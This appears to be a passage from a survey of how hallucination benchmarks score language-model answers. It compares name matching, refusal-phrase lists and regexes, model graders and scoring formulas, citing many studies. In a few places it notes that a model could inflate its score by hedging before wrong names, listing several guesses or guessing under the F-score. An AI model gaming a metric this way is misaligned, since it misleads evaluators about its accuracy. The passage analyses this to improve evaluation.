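In the other languages, most errors were false alarms caused by spelling. Bengali, for example, has more than one way to write Kingstown, and the model's spelling differed from the one in the gold answer.

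This pattern matters for comparisons between languages because misses make the model look better in English and false alarms make it look worse elsewhere. On capitals, containment scored the model at 86% in English and 37% in Bengali, a gap of 49 points. The human check found errors in 10% of the English labels and 18% of the Bengali ones. If all the English errors were misses and all the Bengali ones false alarms, the real figures would be about 76% and 55%, a gap of 21 points. This is the extreme case and the samples are small, but an average agreement of 88% still leaves room for a large distortion.

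### Why long responses are different

Both checks took place under favorable conditions. The gold answers were short, and TriviaQA comes with several variants for each. In the multilingual study, the prompt called for only a brief answer, and responses could not exceed 50 tokens. The models in the study by Snyder and colleagues had not been trained to follow instructions, so they were unlikely to apologize, hedge or correct the user as a chatbot does. They mostly named something, correctly or incorrectly.

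A chatbot's response of several paragraphs may mention a dozen names, because it compares the author with her husband, rejects a popular theory, or offers three candidates without choosing. If the correct answer is Mary Shelley, a containment check accepts both "It could be Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley or Lord Byron" and "Many people credit Mary Shelley, but they are mistaken." The more names a response contains, the more likely it is to include the right one without giving it as the answer.

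Under containment, adding words to a response can turn a failure into a pass but never a pass into a failure. The model in the earlier example, which gets 90% of its main answers right and adds ten side claims to each, had a failure rate of 34% under strict scoring. Under containment, its failure rate would be at most 10%, provided that the correct main answers use a listed name. A model that answered every question about a Gothic novel by naming every Gothic novelist would score even better.

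Exact match has the opposite bias, since a single extra word makes a response fail. The same verbose model could therefore get a very high or a very low hallucination rate, depending on the matching rule.

Some recent studies use model graders for this reason. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that text matching produces both false matches and missed matches on variants such as "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and uses a model grader instead. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests answers in the form of lists, a model grader agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items (kappa 0.793), which was better than a ROUGE cutoff.

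### What a failed match means

Even when responses are short, a failed match is weak evidence of a hallucination, because the list of names may lack a valid answer. For this reason, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues write in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), a paper on training models to withhold doubtful answers, that an exact-match failure "does not by itself establish a hallucination".

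Their own data support this. One person reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT suggesting the labels. Exact match had marked 62 of them as errors, but the reviewer judged 40 of those correct, 19 wrong and 3 unclear. All 64 responses that exact match had marked correct were correct, and the remaining 24 were abstentions. Terven and colleagues deliberately sampled different kinds of case, so these numbers do not show how often exact match is wrong overall.

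Correcting the labels hardly changed the paper's main result on TriviaQA. The paper compared two ways of choosing which answers to show, and both chose from the same set of answers by the same model, so false alarms affected them in much the same way. In contrast, Kamalloo and colleagues studied systems that wrote in very different styles, and exact match ranked them badly. Matching is safer for comparing systems that phrase their answers alike than for measuring how often any one of them hallucinates.

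### Why researchers still use it

With matching, a laptop can score thousands of responses in seconds. Anyone who has the responses, the gold answers and the code will get exactly the same labels years later, but a model grader may give different labels after its owner updates it.

Failed matches are also easy to explain. Anyone who checks the gold answers can see what caused the Earl of Stockton error, and the test's builders can correct the list and rescore every old response. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a grader on Natural Questions, they could not explain 8% to 19% of the errors they examined. On the long responses from Microsoft's Bing Chat, matching agreed with people 82.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 69.5% of the time, though model graders have improved a great deal since 2023.

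For short answers, matching can save work because its errors are mostly false alarms. Nearly all the answers it passed in EVOUNA were right by relaxed standards, so researchers could accept those and have people, or a better grader, read only the failures. This would have caught most of the false alarms among the InstructGPT answers, but it would not catch response F, which passes and so is never reread.

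## Detecting refusals by their wording

Name matching marks both "Percy Shelley" and "I don't know" as wrong, because neither contains the correct name, "Mary Shelley". If a test counts only false statements as hallucinations, its scoring must distinguish between these two answers. Many programs use refusal-phrase matching for this. They classify the whole response as an abstention if it contains any phrase from a list.

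On tasks where the model is supposed to answer, Ravichander and colleagues calculate HALOGEN's hallucination score only from responses not labeled as abstentions. If a listed phrase appears anywhere in a response, a false claim in that response therefore doesn't count toward the score.

### What the lists contain

HALOGEN's list has 26 phrases. Some are everyday wordings, such as "Unfortunately,", "I don't", "Sorry" and "I'm not familiar with". Others suit a system that searches the web, such as "No sources found" and "Try a more general question".

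Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a much shorter list in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*. Their method of choosing a model's next word steers the model toward declining when neither its training nor a supplied passage contains the answer. To measure how often this works, they use a program that searches for seven phrases: "unknown answer", "answer is unknown", "unable to answer", "no answer", "cannot answer", "don't know" and "do not know".

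A regular expression can cover far more wordings. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, wrote a long one while training models to stop answering questions about a chosen subject, such as Stephen King. One part of it matches "don't", "doesn't" or "do not" followed by a word such as "know", "have" or "cover". Another matches "not" with a word such as "sure", "certain" or "information" anywhere after it.

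In some tests, the phrases are part of the definition of the hallucination rate. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MedMemoryBench*, test how well AI health agents remember a patient's history, and define the rate as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong responses without a refusal phrase}}{\text{all wrong responses}}$$

Their patterns cover statements that the relevant information was not found, that the answer cannot be determined, or that there is too little information. For the 12 memory systems they compared, the rate ranged from 59.9% to 92.1% of wrong responses. A wrong response that declines in unlisted words counts as a hallucination. The researchers compared 200 of their model grader's decisions about whether a response was correct with human ones, but this doesn't test the refusal patterns.

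### Seven responses and three lists

The table applies the three published lists to possible responses to "Who wrote the novel *Frankenstein*?" A "yes" means the program would classify the response as an abstention.

| Response | Does it abstain? | Ravichander and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G: "That is not something I have information about." | yes | no | no | yes |
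| H: "I'm sorry, I can't be certain, but I believe it was Mary Shelley." | no | yes | no | no |
| "Mary Shelley. Unfortunately, the first edition did not name her." | no | yes | no | yes |
| "Mary Shelley. Many readers do not know that she began it at eighteen." | no | no | yes | yes |
| "I don't know for certain, but it was probably Percy Shelley." | no, it guesses | yes | yes | yes |
| "There doesn't seem to be a novel called *Frankenstein*." | no, it denies | yes | no | no |

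All three lists get the first response right, and each makes at least three errors on the other six.

Both lists of fixed phrases miss G because it declines to answer in words they don't include. Adding its wording would fix this case, but a model can decline in countless other ways. The regular expression matches G because it allows any text, including paragraph breaks, between "not" and a later word such as "information" or "certain". It therefore also matches "It was not Percy Shelley, although certain critics have argued that it was", which doesn't decline to answer.

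HALOGEN's list contains "I'm sorry", so H would earn the model no credit for knowing the author. The other two lists happen to avoid this error because they don't include that phrase.

A listed phrase can refer to something other than the model's knowledge, and this becomes more likely as responses get longer. HALOGEN also asks for biographies, and a biography of Justin Bieber that mentioned the song "Sorry" would count as an abstention. In a medical test, a program that simply searched for "not found" would match a doctor's report that a tumor was not found.

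Misclassifying the guess that names Percy Shelley is a worse error for a hallucination test. The response gives the user a wrong name, but all three lists match "I don't know" or part of it, so the program would count as a refusal what a person would see as a hedged wrong answer.

The last response is a false denial. HALOGEN's list includes "There doesn't seem to be" and "There seems to be a mistake in the question". These phrases suit its task about impossible meetings, where a denial is meant to count as an abstention. But if a model used one of them to answer a question about a real novel, its false denial would also be counted as an abstention.

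Even on the meetings task, a listed phrase can cause a hallucination to be scored as an abstention. A response counts as an abstention if it contains a listed phrase, is empty, or does not confirm the meeting according to the model grader. "Unfortunately, no record survives of what Nietzsche and Watt said when they met" would count because of its first word, although it treats the meeting as real. The 83% agreement that Ravichander and colleagues report for this task is for the model grader, so it doesn't show how well the phrase list works by itself.

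### Lists written for safety refusals

Some phrase lists come from research on safety refusals, in which a model declines a request because it might cause harm. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies how often models refuse to help people defend computer systems. Its patterns include "I can't help", "against my guidelines" and "could be misused for". None of these is a natural way to say that you don't know who wrote a book.

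A safety refusal can use the same wording for different requests, such as "I can't help with that" for both a computer virus and a poison, so a short list of phrases can cover many cases. A model that lacks knowledge is more likely to describe what is missing, so its wording depends on the question. It might say that it has no record of a company called Dalete Systems, or that a television series never gives the number of years. It may also add what it does know or offer a guess, which would be odd in a safety refusal.

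*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists five main ways models express it. A model may state that it cannot assist, reject the question, present several views without choosing one, answer cautiously with a warning about risk, or decline to give a concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty. Only the last fits the narrow sense of abstention that most hallucination tests need. A list of refusal phrases that covers all five will also match denials and answers with warnings.

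### Looking for the answer first

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave three models descriptions of defendants and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years, "yes" or "no". To find refusals, they first adapted a list of refusal phrases from XSTest, a test of whether models are too quick to refuse harmless requests. Some responses complained about the question and then answered it.

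The list produced many false matches on what the researchers call soft refusals. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained at length why the prediction was difficult without more information, then answered "yes" in its last paragraph.

The researchers fixed this by changing the order of the search:

1. The program removes punctuation and misleading uses of the two words, such as "yes or no".
2. It looks for clear answers, such as "would be yes" or "leaning towards no".
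3. If it finds none, it looks for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "as an AI".
4. If it finds none of those either, it takes the first "yes" or "no" in the response. A response with neither is a refusal.

Mallari and colleagues read the results and describe the precision and recall as "near-perfect", meaning that nearly all the labels were right and the program missed hardly any cases of each kind. They do not report how many responses they read or how many errors they found.

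A program that used the same order, searching for "Mary Shelley" before "I'm sorry", would rightly mark H correct. But it would class the wrong answer "I'm sorry, I can't be certain, but I believe it was Percy Shelley" as an abstention, because it would not find the gold answer and would then match the refusal phrase. A program can search for both possible answers to a yes-or-no question, but nobody can list every wrong name that a model might give as the author of a novel.

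Searching for the gold answer first also keeps the weaknesses of name matching. The program would mark "I'm sorry, but it was not Mary Shelley" as correct because it would find the name before checking for the apology.

### How well the lists agree with people

Published checks of refusal-phrase matching give very different results. Zhang and colleagues report that their regular expression agreed with human labels in over 95% of sampled cases, while Campbell and colleagues found that theirs agreed for only 80.0% of responses.

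Campbell and colleagues describe their check in more detail. Three of the researchers independently labeled 200 responses, and the majority decided each label. They agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.80 on a version of the statistic for more than two people. The program's agreement with the majority gave a kappa of 0.60. The program found refusals in 50.0% of the responses and people found them in 35.0%. Those percentages are enough to work out the individual counts:

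| | Program: refusal | Program: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: refusal | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| People: not a refusal | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The program missed only five refusals, but more than a third of the responses it reported as refusals were not. Some of these errors may be due to the subject matter, since the patterns include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and a helpful explanation of a suspicious file could easily contain either phrase.

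A programming error could explain others. One pattern appears in the paper as `i can't help|assist|provide`. In a regular expression, the vertical bar separates complete alternatives unless brackets limit it, so this pattern matches any response that contains "assist" or "provide". This may be an abbreviation, but if the program used the pattern as written, it would have counted many helpful responses as refusals.

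Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds, but this conclusion depends on how they chose their sample. The program found refusals in 50.0% of the sample but in only 12.2% of the full set of 2,390 conversations, so the sample was not typical. If the program made errors at the same rates in the full set, 35 of every 100 refusals it reported would be false, and it would miss five refusals in every 100 other responses. About 102 of its 291 reported refusals would then be wrong, but it would also have missed about 105 real ones, so the overall rate would be almost exactly right.

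The figure of over 95% comes from much easier material. Zhang and colleagues first trained their model on refusals based on templates such as "I'm not certain about that", with the name of the forbidden subject added. They then trained it further by rewarding any response to a forbidden question that matched their regular expression. The sampled responses came from this training, so the model, unlike an ordinary chatbot, had been trained to decline in words that the regular expression matches.

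The forbidden questions were about people and works, including Stephen King's first novel, so their subject matter was close to that of many hallucination tests. But the high agreement doesn't show that the same expression would work on another model. The paper also doesn't give the number of responses checked or the number of people who labeled them.

Mallari and colleagues' program had another advantage, because they asked the model for one of two words and gave it the start of a sentence to complete. Campbell and colleagues let their models write anything. They also defined refusal more broadly, to include generic advice that avoided useful details. A list of phrases is poorly suited to finding such advice, which counts as a refusal because of what it leaves out.

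These checks therefore measure how well a list suits particular models, prompts and definitions. A researcher who borrows a list for a new test would have to check it again on that test's responses. Including long responses and hedged answers in the sample would help, because almost any list will do well on short replies such as "I don't know."

### Asking a model whether a response abstains

An alternative is to describe abstention to a language model and ask it to label each response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to label responses to more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have false premises, some have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine.

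The detector is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. It receives the question, the response and a long prompt that explains what abstention looks like in seven situations, and it replies only "Yes" or "No". Abstentions include "I don't know", a request for clarification, and "Leopards don't have wings" in reply to a question about how fast winged leopards fly. The detector can therefore recognize abstentions that contain no stock phrase, including G.

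To check the detector, the researchers collected 300 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Three of the researchers labeled every response as a full abstention, a partial abstention or no abstention, and settled disagreements by discussion. They used half of the responses to improve the detector and tested it on the other half, where it was right 88% of the time.

That is better than the 80.0% for Campbell and colleagues' patterns, but the two figures come from different responses and use different definitions. With about 150 test responses, the detector's true accuracy could plausibly be a few points higher or lower. Kirichenko and colleagues chose a mix of responses that an earlier version had labeled as abstentions and as answers, so the sample probably contained more difficult cases than a random one.

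The detector's prompt includes both the response and a label stating whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias the results. Although the prompt includes a warning that the label may be wrong, a small model might still rely on it and count a vague response to an unanswerable question as an abstention. A better test would hide the label, since whether a response abstains doesn't depend on whether it should have.

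The definition is also broader than most hallucination tests need. It includes answers with enough doubt or caveats, so a detector that followed the prompt correctly might class H as an abstention, as HALOGEN's list does because of an apology. The broad definition suits AbstentionBench, which measures whether models notice that a question has no definite answer. On a question about *Frankenstein*, it would group a right answer that has caveats with "I don't know."

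### Between answering and declining

H is hard to label because it both declines and answers. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention and give the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." They represent abstention as a number $r(x, y)$ for a question $x$ and a response $y$, which is 1 if the model declines completely, 0 if it simply answers, and in between if it does some of both.

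Most of the scores in their survey handle only full answers and full abstentions. They suggest giving partial abstentions a weighted score, with some credit for declining and some for the answer. A response that answers half of a question and declines the rest would then not have to count as either a full answer or a full abstention.

A hallucination test would need to choose the weights carefully. H and the same response with Percy Shelley's name are equally hedged, so they would receive the same value of $r$. If caution earned credit regardless of the answer, a model could improve its score by putting "I can't be certain" before every wrong name. TruthfulQA avoids this because a hedged false answer still fails its truth score.

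Tests differ most in how they score these hedged wrong answers. One example is "I'm sorry, I can't be certain, but I believe it was Percy Shelley." Under SimpleQA's definitions, this is incorrect because it contradicts the gold answer, despite the hedge. HALOGEN's phrase list classifies it as an abstention. Under the rules of HalluScore, the Arabic test, it is an error but not a hallucination.

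## Using a language model as the grader

For each test question, a program sends the model grader a prompt containing the question, the gold answer, the response, rules for each grade and some graded examples. The model replies with a label. In SimpleQA, the label is A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted, and the program counts the letters.

Unlike a name-matching program, a language model can recognize that Mary Wollstonecraft Godwin is Mary Shelley, and that "It was not Mary Shelley" is a denial. But its labels depend on the wording of the grading rules and on what the model has learned.

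### SimpleQA's grading rules

Wei and colleagues require a response to be complete. In their sample answers about Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha, they grade "Malia" alone as incorrect because it presents half of the answer as the whole. They grade a response as "not attempted" if it names Malia but admits to being unsure about the other child. However, a response can leave out anything the question makes obvious. "Michelle" is enough for the name of Obama's wife, whereas FreshQA rejects "Jeff" as the founder of Amazon.

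A response must not contradict the gold answer either. In the World Cup example, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, but a containment check would pass it because it includes the right player.

Misspelled names are fine if they clearly refer to the same person, so "Hyoong Won Choong" counts as correct for Hyung Won Chung. Hedging does not change whether an answer is right or wrong, so response H is correct despite its hedge.

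The prompt is less clear about false side claims. Response C gives the wrong year for *Frankenstein*, but this doesn't contradict the gold answer "Mary Shelley", so C should be graded correct. However, the prompt accepts a hedged answer only if it contains "no incorrect information". Read literally, that rule would fail C if the model had added "I think".

If C passes, A, B, C and H count as correct under the rules, D and F as incorrect, and E and G as not attempted. The correct ones are the same four that pass FreshQA's Relaxed mode.

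### Two checks with different results

Wei and colleagues did not formally study their grader's accuracy, but they read 300 graded responses, 100 with each grade, and disagreed with only two of the grades. In their other check, an annotator answered 1,000 questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect, and 15 of those 56 grades (27%) were wrong.

These results are compatible. If the grader was right about the 944 answers it passed, the annotator gave 959 correct answers, and the grader wrongly rejected 15 of them, or 1.6%. Those 15 made up a large share of the reported errors because the annotator made so few real ones. Likewise, as models become more accurate, the grader's mistakes will make up a larger share of their reported errors, unless the grader improves too.

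Nobody reread the 944 answers that passed, so this check doesn't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

### One response, three grades

Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times and found that SimpleQA's original prompt gave inconsistent labels to denials, approximate numbers, and correct answers with extra information.

The original prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer, so the allowed error depended on how precisely someone had written that answer. For a gold answer of "120k", both 115k and 124k counted as correct. But when the gold answer was 8,282 United Nations volunteers, 8,333 counted as incorrect, although it was less than 1% off.

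Haas and colleagues instead wrote an acceptable range into each numeric gold answer. Small counts must still be exact, but the margin is about 1% for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones. The answer of 8,333 volunteers now passes. However, the new rule is sometimes stricter. The range for "120k" in the revised prompt is 118k to 122k, so 115k and 124k would now fail.

Rewriting the numeric answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. This score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the ones the model attempted.

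Under the revised rule, the grader ignores corrections to the question and any other extra information, because "only the direct answer matters". This is relaxed scoring, so response C counts as correct.

The third change is that a response must now commit to one candidate answer before the grader can mark it "correct" or "incorrect." In the original prompt, an example response that guesses at three pairs of names for Obama's daughters, including the right pair, is graded "incorrect." The revised prompt has almost the same example, now graded "not attempted."

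Consider the response "It could be Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley or Lord Byron":

| Scorer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Containment | correct |
| SimpleQA's prompt (2024) | incorrect |
| SimpleQA Verified's prompt (2025) | not attempted |

Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent models from gaining by listing guesses. The original grading prompt counts such a list as a wrong answer, whereas the revised prompt gives it no credit but doesn't count it as wrong. If a researcher defines the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect answers, then under the revised prompt, giving three wrong names without choosing one doesn't raise a model's rate, although giving one wrong name does.

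### FreshQA's automatic grader

FreshQA's two modes require different judgments, so Vu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each, which worked better than one combined prompt. Their grader, FreshEval, receives the question, a list of valid answers and the response, then writes a short comment about the response before giving its verdict.

To check the language model's grading, two of the researchers graded the same 100 responses, half of them to questions with false premises. On average, the model agreed with them on 96.5% of responses under Relaxed and 96% under Strict, while the researchers agreed with each other on 99% and 96%. All of the model's disagreements with them under Strict involved false premises. On those 50 responses, the model agreed under Strict with one researcher on 94% and with the other on 90%, and the researchers agreed with each other on 92%.

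The grader did as well as a person on this small sample, but strict scoring can depend on facts that are missing from the prompt. The prompt for a *Frankenstein* question would contain the name "Mary Shelley" but no dates. To fail response C, the grader would have to identify 1823 as wrong without a reference date. Vu and colleagues tried adding search results to the prompt, but this did not improve the grader's agreement with people.

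### More recent checks

Newer graders also agree closely with people when comparing short answers with gold answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labeled 400 short responses without seeing the labels from the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, compared with 0.95 between the two people. Agreement was highest on the math questions. On HotpotQA, the two people's kappa was only 0.85.

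Good graders also tend to agree. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as graders on 4,160 responses, using a prompt adapted from SimpleQA's, and reports 98.2% agreement. Most of the disagreements were about partial or unclear answers. Switching graders would therefore have changed few labels, but both models could still be wrong about the same response.

In a less favorable check, the grader in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) judged 92% of short answers correctly.

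*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of grader designs. It covers 60 graders, one for each combination of ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each grader labeled the same 600 answers to very hard exam questions and was given the gold answer to each question. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and more reasoning made no difference.

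That figure may be somewhat too high. People decided the "true" label for only 47 of the 600 answers. For the other 553, it was the label that at least 90% of the graders had given, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would count as correct.

### The prompt and the choice of model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that graders with similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. They measured leniency, the share of a grader's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

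A grader that is wrong about 3.5% of 600 answers makes 21 errors. If it accepts 15 wrong answers and rejects six right ones, it counts nine too many answers as correct and overstates the model's accuracy by 1.5 points. If a more detailed prompt changes the split to nine and 12, the grader understates accuracy by 0.5 points. The reported accuracy falls by two points, although the number of errors is the same. This change is small compared with the difference between FreshQA's two modes, but it is large enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

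Rewording a grader's instructions can change its labels even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests 25 graders on 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. A grader may also change its label when it receives an identical prompt twice, so the study measures this variation first. Rewording reduced agreement further on all four tasks, and by a meaningful amount on two. Within one family of models, larger ones were not reliably more stable.

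Changing the definition of hallucination can have a much larger effect. Valjakka and colleagues showed that the same grader can give very different hallucination rates for the same responses, depending on whether hallucination is defined by faithfulness to a reference or by factual correctness.

### When the grader and the gold answer disagree

A grader that has learned a lot about the world may reject the gold answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing gold answers with wrong ones. They wrote one response to match the original gold answer and another to match the replacement, then had 13 graders compare each response with the gold answer in the prompt. For example, if the prompt gave the wrong goalkeeper as the gold answer, a response that named him should have passed.

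The table shows the accuracy of five graders with the original gold answers and with random replacements of the same type, such as one person for another. PopQA has mostly "who" questions, and SciQ has science questions. A grader that guessed would score about 50%.

| Grader | PopQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% → 70.9% | 98.5% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.2% → 85.7% | 96.0% → 36.2% |
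| Qwen-3-30B | 99.5% → 86.5% | 98.6% → 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.7% → 97.8% | 99.0% → 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% → 99.3% | 97.6% → 95.3% |

The graders' most common error was rejecting a response that matched the false gold answer. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the grader's own wrong answer to the question. This suggests that the graders could do the task but relied on their own knowledge over the prompt.

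Stronger instructions helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's drop on questions from Natural Questions from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made the drop slightly larger with random replacements but smaller with plausible ones. The models trained to reason did much better, so this problem may be less serious with current graders than with those of 2024.

Random replacements are also an extreme case, since no real test would list Queen Elizabeth II as a goalkeeper. More realistically, a gold answer might have become true after the grader's training ended, and the grader could then reject a correct response and accept an outdated one.

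However, a grader may be right to override a gold answer that is wrong. The rules in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment* allow this "sparsely", and the grader in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* sometimes used outside knowledge. A grader that always follows the gold answer will repeat its errors. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so these errors could matter as much as the grader's own mistakes.

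Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured this problem on answers from EVOUNA, the 2023 collection of human judgments. They had people look up the facts without seeing the gold answers. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were true, and about 4% of those labeled correct were false. Some gold answers were out of date, and others left out valid alternatives.

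Model graders that saw only the gold answers made many of the same errors. On 26 true answers that the gold answers seemed to rule out, they gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, where 1 means certainly correct. Graders that also received facts from Wikipedia gave these answers average scores between 0.65 and 0.78.

Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader called FactForm. It normally accepts a response that matches a gold answer. If the response doesn't match, the grader consults a short note based on Wikipedia. A separate step writes this note from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot influence the search.

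### Sentences with "not"

A grader also has to recognize that one "not" can reverse the meaning of a response. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* with NegHalu, a set of 1,950 pairs of texts. In each pair, a model had added "not" to a text, making a true statement false or a false one true. The researchers checked all the pairs by hand.

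Four small open models then judged whether each text contained a hallucination. On the answers to questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% after the change, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models mostly erred by calling true negated statements hallucinations. Three parts of the test, covering answers, dialogue and summaries, contained equal numbers of true and false texts. Across these parts, the four models accepted true texts without the added "not" in 1,350 of 2,400 judgments (56%), but accepted true texts with it in only 340 of 2,400 (14%). Such a grader could easily mark response E, "Percy Shelley did not write it", as a hallucination under a criterion that should pass it.

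These models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and two of them scored below 50% on the question-answering texts even before anyone added a "not". Seo and colleagues did not test larger models, so their results are weak evidence about graders such as GPT-5. But they are a good reason to check a small, cheap model before using it to grade denials. Neither sample cases nor step-by-step reasoning reliably fixed the problem.

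### Grading claim by claim

These graders all give one verdict on a whole response. Another method splits the response into separate claims and checks each one. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues compared the two methods at EURECOM, a French engineering school, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025).

The test started with 100 questions that had paragraph-length answers. A program produced five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to a badly corrupted text, by changing more facts at each step. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from July 4, 1776, to August 5, 1776, and then to August 5, 1781. A good factuality score should fall steadily from the first version to the last, so its correlation with the level of corruption should be close to −1.

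For six open models that scored each answer as a whole, the correlation ranged from −0.62 to −0.74. RAGAS, a claim-by-claim metric that used GPT-4o-mini, reached −0.87. The difference was not just due to the choice of model, since Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of −0.74 when it scored whole answers and −0.83 when it only split the text into claims for a second program to check.

The test favors a method that counts errors, because the corrupted versions differ in their number of errors. It is less relevant to relaxed scoring. In the example, the question is from whom the United States won its independence, and the text keeps the right answer, Britain, until the fifth and last version changes it to Spain. A relaxed grader should fail only that version, so it would look insensitive on this test.

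RAGAS also compares claims with the gold answer. This works when the gold answer is a full paragraph, but on a test with short gold answers, such as SimpleQA, the metric would penalize true claims that the gold answer doesn't include, just as reference faithfulness does.

### Graders and matching on the same answers

Feng and colleagues ran several scorers on the same short answers and compared them with people's judgments of the facts:

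| Scorer | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Model grader, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The ordinary model grader did better than containment on both measures, but it still rejected about a fifth of the right answers, largely because of gaps in the gold answers. FactForm rejected far fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. On answers that EVOUNA had labeled correct, the ordinary grader made fewer errors than FactForm, so looking up facts may not be worthwhile when the gold answers are complete and up to date.

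A model grader is better for responses in full sentences because it can accept a paraphrase or a name that no list contains, and it can reject response F, which containment passes. Cost is now a minor objection. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer for an ordinary grader and $0.0034 for two runs of FactForm. At those prices, grading one model on all of SimpleQA would cost about $3.50 or $15, respectively.

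Keeping a grader the same over time is harder. About 2% of the ordinary grader's labels changed between two runs with the same model and prompt. Feng and colleagues recorded an identifier with every reply to confirm that no update had changed the model during their study. A different model may also leave some answers ungraded. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers when given the ordinary graders' prompts.

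Researchers often don't validate a model grader against human judgment, a check that would reveal such problems. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model grader explicitly did so.

The criterion is also easier to overlook in a grading prompt than in a matching program. A reader has to find one rule in a 1,124-word prompt to learn whether SimpleQA Verified allows a wrong publication date, and then trust that the grader followed it.

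## From labels to a hallucination rate

Once a scorer has labeled every response, a formula turns the labels into a single number. Tests use different formulas, and changing the formula can reverse the ranking of two models even if every label stays the same.

### When a guess pays

Let $c$ be the number of correct responses, $i$ the number of incorrect ones, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $n$ the number of questions not attempted. SimpleQA has no partial grade, so there $p$ is zero. The simplest score is accuracy:

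$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+i+p+n}$$

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, $c/(c+i)$. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value:

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

An answer adds 2 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, and a right one also adds 2 to the numerator. An unanswered question adds only 1 to the denominator, so a wrong answer lowers the score more than a blank does, but the difference is too small to discourage guessing. A guess raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the F-score the model would get by leaving the question blank. Since F can't exceed 1, any guess that is more than 50% likely to be right raises the expected score, as Wei and colleagues prove.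 A model with a low score gains even from guesses that are much less likely to be right.

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and leaves 60 blank. Its F-score is 42.9%. If it instead guesses on those 60 and gets a quarter of them right, it ends up with 45 right and 55 wrong. Its F-score rises to 45.0%, even though it makes more than five times as many errors.

Wei and colleagues suggest closing this loophole with a fixed penalty for each error. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the average score is

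$$\frac{c - k\,i}{c+i+p+n}$$

If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, a guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q - k(1-q)$ points on average, which is positive only if $q$ is above $k/(1+k)$. With a one-point penalty, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a nine-point penalty, it should be more than 90% sure. None of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 would have scored above zero with the nine-point penalty. The model that guessed 60 times would drop from 0.20 to −0.10 with a one-point penalty.

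### One set of labels, two winners

SimpleQA results from 2024 for two long-obsolete models show how much the formula can matter. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and left 1.0% unanswered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and left 35.0% unanswered.

| Score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.2% | 28.9% | GPT-4o |
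| F-score | 38.4% | 35.0% | GPT-4o |
| Right minus wrong, in points | −22.6 | −7.2 | Claude |
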